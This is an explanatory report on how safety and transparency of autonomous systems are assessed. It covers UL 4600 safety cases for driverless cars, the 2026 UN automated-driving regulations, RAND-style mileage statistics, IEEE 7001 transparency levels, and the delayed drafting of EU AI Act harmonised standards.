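About 3,000 trials without a miss support the 99.9% figure with 95% confidence, by the same formula as for the simulator tests of car drivers. But this works only if the trials resemble real streets, so the first claim depends on the third. For example, 3,000 trials with the same volunteer in a pale jacket would show very little about how often the vehicle would miss other people.

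The assessor checks these links. The assessor should notice if the developer changed the detection software after the trials, because the evidence then no longer supports the claim. The assessor should also notice if the report on the mud tests is missing or if the developer has skipped a relevant item in UL 4600.

Once the assessor has closed the gaps, the developer may conform to UL 4600, but the safety case still allows the taxi to miss one pedestrian in 1,000 at 30 metres. If the fleet meets 50,000 pedestrians in its path at night each year, it could detect up to 50 of them late. It might detect some of those 50 at 25 metres and stop in time, and it might hit others. A rival developer might aim for only a 99% detection rate, which takes just 299 trials to show and allows up to 500 late detections a year for the same number of pedestrians. Both could conform, because each developer decides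 how much risk is acceptable. The assessor can check that the developer has defined this limit and argued that the taxi meets it, but UL 4600 provides no number to compare the limit with.

The wording of a claim can matter as much as the number. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona, while the car's human backup driver was looking away. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her earlier movements. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. A claim that the car "detects objects in the road at night" would have been true of this crash, but it would not have shown that the car could avoid hitting her. Uber later joined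 the panel that approved UL 4600.

### Arguing for what you already believe

In 2011 the computer scientist Nancy Leveson objected that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. An earlier example is the safety case that the manufacturer of Britain's Nimrod military patrol planes completed for the fleet in 2005. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people who worked on it had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades.

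Suppose that a driverless taxi's camera and laser scanner each miss one pedestrian in 100. The developer multiplies the two figures and claims that both sensors miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000. This is correct only if the sensors fail independently. If half of each sensor's misses happen in heavy spray that blinds both, they miss the same pedestrian about once in 200, or 50 times as often as the developer claims. An engineer who hopes for a low figure has little reason to look for conditions that affect both sensors.

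Habli, Alexander and Hawkins work at the University of York, where much of the research behind modern safety cases began. In *Safety Cases*, they nevertheless consider confirmation bias a credible risk, and they find little evidence that safety cases improve safety. They dismiss some other criticisms, such as the complaint that engineers only write a safety case once the system is finished.

The main study that Habli and colleagues discuss, a NASA review by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. Other publications describe large projects that used safety cases successfully, but Habli and colleagues regard these accounts as "little more than detailed anecdotes". As an alternative to safety cases, critics have proposed detailed, prescriptive standards for each industry that developers would have to follow.

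There are good replies to the charge of bias. An engineer who believes a taxi is safe will believe it with or without a safety case, and writing down the reasons at least lets other people challenge them. For example, a reviewer can ask for proof that the two sensors are independent, a claim that an ordinary folder of test results might not state. The lists in UL 4600 also push developers to look for problems they would rather not think about.

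These replies depend on a reviewer who wants to find mistakes and knows enough to do so. UL 4600 is weaker here than it might be, because its independent assessor mainly checks completeness and traceability, while the development team judges the technical substance. An assessor could confirm that the independence claim points to a report without knowing that the report ignored spray. A developer worried about bias could do more than the standard requires, for example by paying a second team to try to prove the safety case wrong.

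The lack of evidence for safety cases is harder to answer. Habli and colleagues point out that almost nobody has measured the effect of other safety activities either, so a fair test would compare safety cases with the alternatives. They doubt that safety cases have no effect, since the money spent on them at least comes out of other safety work. They want researchers to compare rival explanations of what the effect is. One is that engineers who write an argument may discover contradictions and change the design. Another is that they may produce a document for the regulator that the designers never read.

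Habli and colleagues sketch a study of aircraft software that would compare a structured safety case, a detailed log of hazards and the usual DO-178C paperwork. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to find out how well people understood how software could contribute to an accident, and then count safety events over five years of operation. A clearer argument might plausibly make almost no difference to the wheel-brake software of a piloted airliner, which engineers already know how to build, but reduce accidents when an unmanned aircraft steers itself along a taxiway. They concede that the study would be expensive and that observing real projects is more feasible.

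If safety cases are especially suited to new technologies, driverless cars are among the best uses for them. Prescriptive standards are also less attractive for these cars, because a committee can't prescribe proven safety steps when none exist yet. That is a sensible reason to require safety cases, but it isn't evidence that they work, and regulators have started requiring them without waiting for such evidence.

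### Governments adopt the idea

UL 4600 is voluntary, though a bill in the US Congress, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require a safety case for driverless commercial lorries that cross state lines. In 2022, the European Union adopted rules under which authorities assess a manufacturer's "safety concept" for a fully automated vehicle. On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules, adopted two regulations on automated driving that apply the approach much more widely.

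Only governments can vote in WP.29, though manufacturers, laboratories and campaign groups can propose and comment. The forum needed two regulations because its members belong to two different treaties.

| | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| How countries adopt it | a qualified majority of those present and voting | consensus of those present and voting |
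| Whom it suits | countries whose authorities approve a type of vehicle before sale, such as EU members | countries with other systems too, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles |
| What happens next | it takes effect unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object | each country decides how much of it to put into national law |

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) describes the voting rules and recommends that the EU support both texts. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that the rules would take effect in about a month. But Regulation 185 can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because the United Nations' treaty notice (2026) is dated 30 July and gives countries six months to object.

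The global regulation doesn't bind anyone until a country adopts it. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked for public comments on the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), but the law firm Sidley thinks the US almost certainly won't copy the text into its own rules. China has moved faster, publishing a mandatory national standard on 30 July 2026. Its delegate had earlier told the drafters that the Chinese rules would build on the UN text and add more detail.

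### Square brackets

A group of government and industry experts wrote the drafts. About 90 people attended a session in Shanghai in February 2026. The experts put unsettled passages in square brackets and carried on, so readers of a UN draft, unlike readers of most published standards, can see where the text is still open.

The drafts that WP.29 discussed in March still had brackets, which the experts removed before the vote in June. Some brackets only held a place for the regulation's number, but others enclosed substantive text, such as a braking threshold of 4 metres per second squared in a table that also covers what a vehicle does when it can't continue the trip. Extracts from meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, show that in May the experts discovered the group had left out changes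 it had already agreed on, and had to put them back.

At the same meeting, an organisation called Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. The draft already listed animal behaviour among the things a vehicle may encounter, but the proposal would have changed a definition that many other clauses depend on. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the question until July, after the vote. They could keep to the timetable by moving the disagreement to the next revision, as the chair of an ISO committee can.

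### What an authority examines

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft global regulation, which has the same main parts as Regulation 185. A manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for handling safety from the vehicle's design to its retirement, with regular internal and external audits. It must describe the conditions in which the vehicle may drive itself, including roads, speeds, weather and light. It must also write a safety case, test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and record data and report safety problems after launch.

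The regulation sets only broad requirements for the driving itself. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". No manufacturer can prove this by testing, and the regulation doesn't specify an acceptable collision rate. The authority therefore judges how good the argument and evidence are. It can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests, and it must decide whether a simulation is realistic enough to count.

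In working papers on guidance for authorities, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, the European Commission proposed that assessors could choose test scenarios based on the claims in the safety case. They could run these inside, at the edge of or outside the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the vehicle. For the night-time taxi, an assessor could switch off a street lamp. Letting assessors choose the tests improves on an audit of completeness, because it gives the authority product evidence that the developer didn't select. SAE International proposed that if the vehicle crashes during testing, the manufacturer must find the root cause and show that it has dealt with any part the system played.

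Manufacturers must show that the vehicle is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". They could compare the vehicle with a model of how fast an attentive person brakes, or with a description of how a good driver behaves. Under a later proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers explain how they apply the phrase, and no approach ranks above another. UL 4600 left developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. The UN regulations add a benchmark, but manufacturers still have a good deal of say over what it means.

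Disagreement over safety cases matters more under the 1958 Agreement, because countries that apply a regulation recognise each other's approvals. If a German authority would reject the taxi's safety case and an authority elsewhere would accept it, the manufacturer has a reason to apply elsewhere. Nobody has yet given the same safety case to several authorities to see whether they reach the same decision, but they probably would not always agree, given the disagreements over a pod travelling at 25 km/h.

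The drafters know that the text has gaps. In September 2026 Britain listed places where Regulation 185 sets a requirement without a way to assess it, or an assessment without a matching requirement. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also lists a Japanese paper on "end-to-end" driving, in which one AI model handles everything from camera images to steering. Engineers can't easily find out why such a model missed a pedestrian, which also makes it harder to argue in advance that it won't miss one. Japan proposed first identifying the problems and then deciding whether these systems need their own requirements. The motoring federation FIA sensibly called the regulations a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology", and a second phase of drafting has begun.

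Monitoring after launch should expose some of the mistakes that an authority misses, if manufacturers report honestly. In October 2023 a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Cruise's first crash reports to the US regulator left out the dragging. The UN regulations require the vehicle to store data in a form that authorities can read, which lets them check the manufacturer's account.

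### How many miles are enough

A company that could show its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do would have better evidence than any argument about sensors. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how much driving this would take in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used an American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. As with the failure rate of aircraft software, an operator who wants 95% confidence that its fleet is no worse than this needs m million miles without a death, where e^(−0.0109m) = 0.05:

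m = −ln(0.05) / 0.0109 ≈ 275 million miles

To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers in the United States, a test fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. One death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

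A good fleet can easily fail this test. The next table gives the chance that a fleet reaches 275 million miles without a death.

| The fleet's true death rate | Chance of no deaths in 275 million miles |
|---|---|
| the same as human drivers' | 5% |
| half | 22% |
| one-fifth | 55% |
| one-tenth | 74% |

Showing that a fleet is as safe as the average human driver would take 275 million miles without a death, and even a fleet twice as safe would probably have a death before driving that far. The average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, whereas the standard in the UN regulations is a competent and careful driver. If such a driver has half the average death rate, the fleet would need 550 million miles without a death to show that it meets the standard.

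Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of September 2025, about 31 million of them in the previous three months. At that pace it would reach 275 million around December 2026. But by the end of September 2025, at least two people had already died in crashes that involved its cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in one of the other vehicles. In Tempe that September, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, and a different car then struck the rider.

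How to count these deaths is a matter of judgement. Neither death suggests that Waymo's cars drive badly, but leaving them out would unfairly favour Waymo unless researchers also left out the deaths of people who crashed into careful human drivers. Counting them in full is unfair to Waymo, because the national rate counts each death once, even if three vehicles were in the crash. With so few deaths, one such choice can change the answer by hundreds of millions of miles.

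Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can learn from them sooner. At the 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, a fleet would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without an injury as evidence that it injures people no more often than human drivers do. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, found 92% fewer liability claims for injuries and 88% fewer for property damage over 25.3 million Waymo miles than among human drivers.

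This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where they operated. Only a very large error could make an increase look like a reduction of 80 or 90%. Waymo was involved in both studies, which is a reason for outsiders to repeat them, and they can do so because American companies have to report such crashes to the regulator. The studies are weaker evidence about deaths, which depend more on high speeds, and no evidence about other companies' cars. They also combine results from several versions of the software, and a new version could be worse.

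An authority has to decide before most of these miles have been driven, so researchers are looking for earlier warnings. The European Commission has tested two, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision if nobody changed course. It used American recordings of ordinary people's driving, which included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near misses. When a crash was paired with a stretch of normal driving, the distance measure correctly distinguished the crash about 88% of the time, and the time measure about 83%. Both would be useful in a safety case, although driverless cars may crash in different ways from people.

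Crash statistics can also miss a hazard until someone gets hurt. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses at least 19 times. Nobody was injured, so the incidents did not affect the injury rate. Waymo recalled the software that December. A developer that had to explain in advance what its cars would do when a school bus put out its stop sign might have found the problem before it endangered children.

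## Measuring the transparency of autonomous systems with IEEE 7001

The UN regulations require driverless vehicles to store data that authorities can read after a crash. Passengers, bystanders and courts may also want to know why a vehicle acted as it did, but most of them could do little with a raw data file. IEEE 7001, a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, sets out what designers can give each of these groups. IEEE published it in March 2022, more than five years after approving the project (IEEE, 2022). It applies to software such as chatbots and credit-scoring systems as well as to robots and vehicles.

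The drafters first had to decide what transparency means. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper by 13 members of the working group, cites a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI called for transparency. The guidelines define it in different ways, and often vaguely, so the group wrote its own definition. It defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to someone with a stake in the system. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form that is meaningful to that person.

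What is meaningful depends on who is asking, so the standard has five groups:

- users, who want to know what the system is doing and why;
- the public and bystanders, who need to know that they are dealing with a machine and what it records about them;
- safety certifiers, who examine how the developer tested the system;
- accident investigators, who reconstruct what went wrong;
- lawyers and expert witnesses, who interpret the investigators' findings and may also look at how the company manages its work.

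A system gets a separate rating for each group, from 0 (no transparency) to 5.

### Levels for users and investigators

The next table gives two versions of the levels for users. The first is Winfield and colleagues' abridged version for robots. The second comes from a slightly later draft that Schor, Norval and colleagues showed to designers for *Mind The Gap* (2024). *Mind The Gap* reports no significant differences between that draft and the published standard that affected the study.

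| Level | What a robot's users get | Wording of the later draft, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a manual that describes how the robot will behave in different circumstances | accessible information, with scenarios and general principles |
| 2 | the manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | interactive training material |
| 3 | an answer to "why did you just do that?" | a brief, immediate explanation of the latest activity |
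| 4 | an answer to "what would you do if…?" | a brief, immediate explanation of activity in a given situation |
| 5 | not defined | a continuous explanation that adapts to the user |

A designer can provide the simulation instead of the manual, so an assessor lists every level that the robot meets. For accident investigators, each level includes the ones below it. Suppose the delivery robot from earlier sections hits a pedestrian:

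| Level | What the robot must have | What investigators might learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a device that records the scene around the robot | she stepped out from behind a van |
| 2 | a time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and motor outputs | she was in the camera's view for two seconds, but the wheels kept turning |
| 3 | a log that follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions | the robot decided to carry on |
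| 4 | a log that also gives the reasons for those decisions | it took her for a lamp post |
| 5 | tools from the designers for visualising the log | how all these events fit together, with less work |

According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the simple recorders in driverless cars showed what went wrong but not why. Only level 4 of IEEE 7001 guarantees that investigators can find out why. Even level 3 was out of reach for most robots in 2021, because there was no general standard for robot logs. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) offered a first draft of such a logging standard in May 2022, two months after IEEE 7001 came out.

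### Assessing a robot teddy bear

Winfield and colleagues demonstrate a transparency assessment on RoboTED, an imaginary teddy bear that chats with children over the internet, recognises faces through cameras in its eyes, and crawls. An earlier risk assessment had found hazards ranging from overheating batteries to a child believing that the toy cares about them. It also recommended adding a data recorder, because nobody could properly investigate an accident without one. The transparency assessment assumes that the designers added it.

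| Group | Level | What the assessor finds | What the next level would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | a manual for parents, and an interactive online guide for parents and children | a "why did you just do that?" function |
| Public | 1 | the toy announces that it is a robot when it starts up or wakes | visible signs of where its sensors are, and public information about the data it stores |
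| Certifiers | 2 | a certificate under a toy safety standard, and descriptions of the system and how the maker validated it | a high-level model or simulation of the toy |
| Investigators | 2 | a data log | a log that follows a standard and includes decisions |
| Lawyers | 2 | an ethical risk assessment that lawyers can read | company procedures for ethical governance |

The standard sets no overall pass mark. Winfield and colleagues say an ethical risk assessment should determine which levels a product needs. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for any one group, so a driverless lorry with a good manual and no recorder would comply. Winfield and colleagues rightly warn that simply calling a system "compliant" would be misleading, and they want companies to publish the rating for each group.

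A strict assessor might dispute some of RoboTED's ratings. Level 1 for users requires a manual that describes how the robot will behave, but the evidence listed covers how to use the toy, its risks and how to protect personal data. The rule for the public requires a system to identify itself at the start of any interaction, and a child who arrives after RoboTED has woken up would miss the announcement. These may only be gaps in a short illustration. The paper's other example, a vacuum cleaner for hospitals, also has a gap, because its designers aim for level 3 for investigators without naming a standard for the log to follow.

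### Why the group chose yes-or-no questions

*IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022) has 21 authors. Of the 13 people who wrote the 2021 paper, nine worked at universities, nearly all in robotics, computing or engineering. The others came from the technology company NEC, the lender Synchrony Financial and two other firms. None of the 13 listed an affiliation with a certification agency, an accident investigation body or a law firm, although three of the standard's five stakeholder groups do that kind of work.

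The five groups probably don't just reflect the members' professions, because the working group's scope statement, which StandICT.eu's *IEEE* page reproduces, named all five while the standard was still a plan. The statement also included the question "why did you just do that?". The members' interests are easier to see in the levels. Winfield, a roboticist who chaired the group, has long worked on flight recorders for robots, and the levels for investigators amount to a specification for one.

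Unlike energy consumption, transparency has no natural unit, so the group described features and asked whether each is demonstrably present. It settled on five levels as a compromise between drawing fine distinctions and keeping the levels noticeably different. Level 1 requires features that well-designed products already had or could easily add. Some higher levels require features that researchers were still working out how to build at the time, because the group wanted to push designers beyond current practice.

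The same wording in IEEE 7001 had to fit a toy, a car and a medical diagnosis program, yet be precise enough for a yes or no answer on whether a system complied. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that they sometimes couldn't foresee what people would want the information for, which made it hard to decide what to require.

### Agreement by definition

The IEEE Standards Association says that assessors can judge the levels objectively. Suppose the delivery robot stops in the middle of the pavement and, when its user asks why, replies that it "detected a condition requiring a stop". Two assessors could both tick level 3 because the robot has the function that the level describes. Their agreement would show that the rule is clear, but the user might still not know why the robot stopped.

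The standard's definition can fairly be read as ruling out this answer, since it requires information to be meaningful and relevant to the cause. But assessors must then judge what is meaningful to a particular user, and they may disagree. The group can make the question easier to answer by asking only whether a feature exists, but assessors then learn less about whether the feature helps.

Assessors may disagree about even the simplest level. Schor and colleagues showed level 1 to a software engineer with 30 years' experience, who objected that it didn't specify who the users were, what they needed to know or whether they had a disability. When asked to imagine checking it, the engineer said, "Nope, can't answer that question". Winfield and colleagues give only one assessment of RoboTED, so their example can't show how often assessors would agree. The specialists who rated the driverless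 pod often disagreed with each other, even though they had written rules.

It is harder to check whether a robot's explanations are accurate than whether it gives them. A language model can now produce a fluent explanation for almost any movement, but that explanation may have nothing to do with the movement's cause. To find out, an assessor would have to compare the robot's explanations with a log of its decisions, which a robot can lack and still get a high transparency rating for users.

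### Do higher levels help people understand?

Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design or build automated systems and interviewed 22 of them in late 2021. Each interviewee considered one of the first three transparency levels for users in one of two examples from the draft standard, a video site that moderates content or a lender that scores loan applicants. The draft recommended all three levels in both examples. Four interviewees found their level appropriate, 11 found it appropriate only under certain conditions, and seven did not find it appropriate. One pointed out that rejected applicants mainly need to know what they can do next.

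The survey also casts doubt on the order of the levels. Each level is supposed to be harder to provide than the last, but half of those who answered called level 2 difficult, compared with 35% for level 3 and 39% for level 4. Most participants were European and came through the researchers' own networks. They gave their opinions as designers, and the study didn't test users' understanding.

Heinisch, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024) tried the standard on users in *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*. They built a mock hardware shop in which a robot, secretly operated by a person, advised customers and asked them to open an account. In one version, based on IEEE 7001, the robot volunteered information about products and data protection, used gestures and warned customers before opening its hand. The researchers also put up explanatory signs.

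All 21 people who met this robot opened an account, which required giving their name and email address. Of the 22 who met a less forthcoming robot, 17 did. But 21 of 22 people in a third group also opened one, and their robot had behaved just like the less forthcoming one up to that point. Chance can evidently produce a gap almost as large as the one transparency seemed to produce. Even a real effect would only show that people had become more willing to hand over personal data, which is not always good.

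Other researchers have tested explanations without using the standard. In *Trust Through Transparency* (2025), 30 students and academics watched a mobile robot that, on some runs, used a model that processes images and text to explain its movements. Their reported understanding rose by 23.3% and their trust by 16.7%. These results are encouraging, but Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model.

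In *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2025) developed a 26-item questionnaire about how transparent a robot seems, using 1,223 participants. In one experiment, 322 people saw pictures of a robot heading for its charging station. According to the paper's 2024 preprint, whether the robot explained itself accounted for about 18% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained. The figure was 3% for how easily people could read the robot's behaviour and 5% for their earlier experience with robots. The same robot can therefore seem more transparent to one person than to another, and an assessor who checks for features would miss this difference.

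None of these studies ran the obvious test of building the same robot at several transparency levels and comparing how well users predict what each version will do.

### Recorders, safety and adoption

A transparent system can still be dangerous. RoboTED's manual warns parents that a child may become addicted to the toy, but the warning doesn't make the toy less addictive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) acknowledges that transparency alone doesn't repair harm or prevent more of it, but argues that public disclosure helps governments, journalists and researchers hold companies to account.

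An event recorder has a clearer link to safety because investigators can use it to prevent the next accident. They could hardly have discovered that Uber's software kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg without a record of its decisions. The length of the recording also matters. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that an aircraft recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds. If mud had covered the delivery robot's camera an hour before the collision, a 30-second log would show that the robot failed to detect the pedestrian but not when the camera was blocked. The draft standard described the recorder's functions only in very general terms, so either length might have qualified.

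There is little public evidence that companies use IEEE 7001. *IEEE 7001-2021*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, lists no use cases. IEEE intended the standard as an "umbrella" from which others could develop standards for particular fields, such as driverless vehicles or healthcare, and Winfield and colleagues said that such standards would be a sign of success. But IEEE's page for the working group lists no other standards or current projects. Companies may be using the standard privately, but the clearest recent application is the imitation hardware shop. Oskar von Stryk, one of the researchers who built the shop, also helped write the standard.

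## Who writes and checks the standards for the EU AI Act

Authorities must presume that a company following the EU AI Act's harmonised standards meets the legal requirements those standards cover, whereas no law rewards a company for following IEEE 7001. The experts who write the harmonised standards therefore have some of the power of legislators, although they are unelected and there is no official public list of their employers.

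The Act's strictest rules for products on the market apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, assist the police or run critical infrastructure. Among other things, developers must manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. But the Act gives no figure for accuracy, so a developer of recruitment software couldn't tell from the text whether wrongly rejecting one good applicant in 20 would be acceptable.

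EU legislators have written much of their product law this way since 1985. They set out "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to European standards. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission explained how this works for AI:

1. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC. It has asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.
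2. The two organisations' joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards, and national standards bodies vote on them.
3. The Commission checks each finished standard against the Act and its own request.
4. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Only then does following it give a presumption of conformity.

An annex matches the clauses of each cited standard to the parts of the Act they cover. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. If two companies sell recruitment software and only one follows the cited standard on quality management, an inspector who thinks that company's procedures are inadequate has to prove it. The other company can use its own procedures but has to show that they satisfy the Act. A cautious lawyer would probably advise both to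 follow the standard.

The presumption matters more because most developers of high-risk systems can assess their own compliance. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that an outside body must examine the developer's quality management for high-risk biometric identification, but internal checks are enough for most other systems. An inspector may therefore be the first outsider to look at a system, and only after it has gone on sale.

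### Court rulings on private texts

Two court cases established that these privately written documents can be part of EU law. In the first, James Elliott Construction sued its supplier, Irish Asphalt, blaming the supplier's crushed rock for cracks in a youth centre it had built in Dublin. A harmonised standard covered this kind of rock, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it could interpret a text that a private organisation had written.

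In October 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law once the Commission has cited them. The Court reasoned that a cited standard has legal effects and that the Commission initiates and supervises the drafting. It also described the Commission's duty to subject this work to "detailed monitoring". The Commission has since written guidance for officials who check standards, and it now lists cited standards in the Official Journal's legislation series rather than its notices series.

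If standards are law, people should presumably be able to read them without paying. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright. Euronews (2024) reported that in March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the refusal and a 2021 ruling upholding it, finding an "overriding public interest" in disclosure.

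Neither ruling settles whether the public may see how a committee wrote a standard. In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the minutes of the working group that handles risk and quality management. The Commission answered in August that it had neither. A few Commission officials can log in to the committee's online folders, but the member list there names only the national body that appointed each expert.

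The Commission also objects on principle, arguing that a draft has no legal effect before citation, so the 2024 ruling doesn't apply to drafts or minutes. It says it would have to refuse requests for them to protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, unless another overriding public interest justified disclosure. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was more cautious. She noted in her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court took no position on minutes or lists of participants.

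The Commission's reading is reasonable, but it gives the public access to the text just when it becomes hard to change. It also prevents readers from finding out why a committee replaced a "shall" with a "should". CEN and CENELEC open each draft to comments during the enquiry, and JTC 21 has a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. But the newsletter, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), refers anyone who wants details of an unfinished standard to their national standards body, because all ongoing projects are confidential. Even during an enquiry, outsiders may not know where to find the draft. A reader commenting on Smith's post about the first draft to reach that stage asked whether people outside CEN could see it anywhere.

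### Missed deadlines and a faster procedure

The Commission first requested standards before the Act was final, and JTC 21 has been behind schedule since then. The main dates come from the Commission, from CEN-CENELEC, and from *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 |
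| May 2023 | the Commission requested standards by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | the EU published the AI Act |
| February 2025 | the Commission reviewed all the drafts |
| June 2025 | the Commission replaced its request and extended the deadline to August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopted a faster procedure for the most delayed drafts |
| May 2026 | the EU's legislators adopted Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed the high-risk duties |
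| October 2026 | the Commission cited the first standard, EN 18286 |

According to a copy of the European Commission's 2025 request, the 2023 request covered the technical areas in the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. Legislators then changed the proposal, so for more than a year the experts were writing standards for a law whose wording wasn't settled.

In February 2025 about a dozen officials read every draft. They found that the technical requirements were at the wrong level of detail, and that the standards had problems with their structure, their scope and how they fitted together. Standards that fit together badly can leave gaps that aren't visible in any single draft. For example, if the risk standard and the data standard each left the choice of a bias test to the other, a developer could follow both without testing for bias.

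At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC's committees adopted two measures to speed up work on the standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small drafting group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and JTC 21 could skip the final vote on a standard that passed its enquiry. The boards wanted the standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026.

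The drafting group was to consist of experts who were already active. This probably saved time, but it also favoured people whose employers could pay for a lot of committee work. The wider working groups would receive each draft only "for information and final comments" before the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC says it made the decision in consultation with the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups.

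ISO's procedure also allows committees to skip the final vote. The important difference is that an ISO committee can correct the draft in response to a good objection and then hold the vote, but when JTC 21 skips the vote, it leaves all comments for the next version.

A trade union might point out during the enquiry that a test for recruitment software misses discrimination against older applicants. If most countries had voted yes and JTC 21 took the faster route, it would publish the faulty test before starting work on a better one. The Commission could refuse to cite the first version, but it would then wait even longer for a usable standard.

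### Did EN 18286 skip the final vote?

EN 18286, which covers quality management, doesn't seem to have been among the six drafts that needed intervention, since CEN-CENELEC announced in its statement about those drafts that the standard's enquiry would begin within weeks. National bodies had from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 to vote and comment. Seventeen partner and liaison organisations, including trade unions and equality bodies, could also send comments.

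iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an entry in an online catalogue, then records "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval" on 11 June 2026. That would be a strange entry for a standard that had skipped the vote. Lumenova AI (2025), a software vendor, adds in an updated post that a revised text went through formal approval after the enquiry. The revision would explain why a vote was necessary.

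CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) announced the approval of EN 18286. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October, two years after the project was approved in October 2024. The standard covers only one of the ten areas, though CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". In late October, JTC 21 was still working on the other nine.

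CEN-CENELEC had called the faster procedure "exceptional and temporary", but a similar rule is now becoming normal for standards on every subject. According to CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process*, a standard that passes its enquiry will usually go straight to publication under changes CEN planned to introduce in two phases from the last quarter of 2026. Committees will still be able to make technical changes first, but they will then have to hold a final vote, which gives a committee in a hurry a reason to leave mistakes for the next revision.

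Regulation 2026/1744 postpones the high-risk duties and gives the missing standards as one reason. The rules for uses such as recruitment were due to apply from August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, have moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

The legislators had a fair reason to wait, because companies would otherwise have had to meet vague duties with almost no agreed way to show compliance. But job applicants will go without the Act's protection for another 16 months, partly because a committee was late. Companies that don't want the duties could benefit from slow drafting, although stalling is not among the published explanations for the delay.

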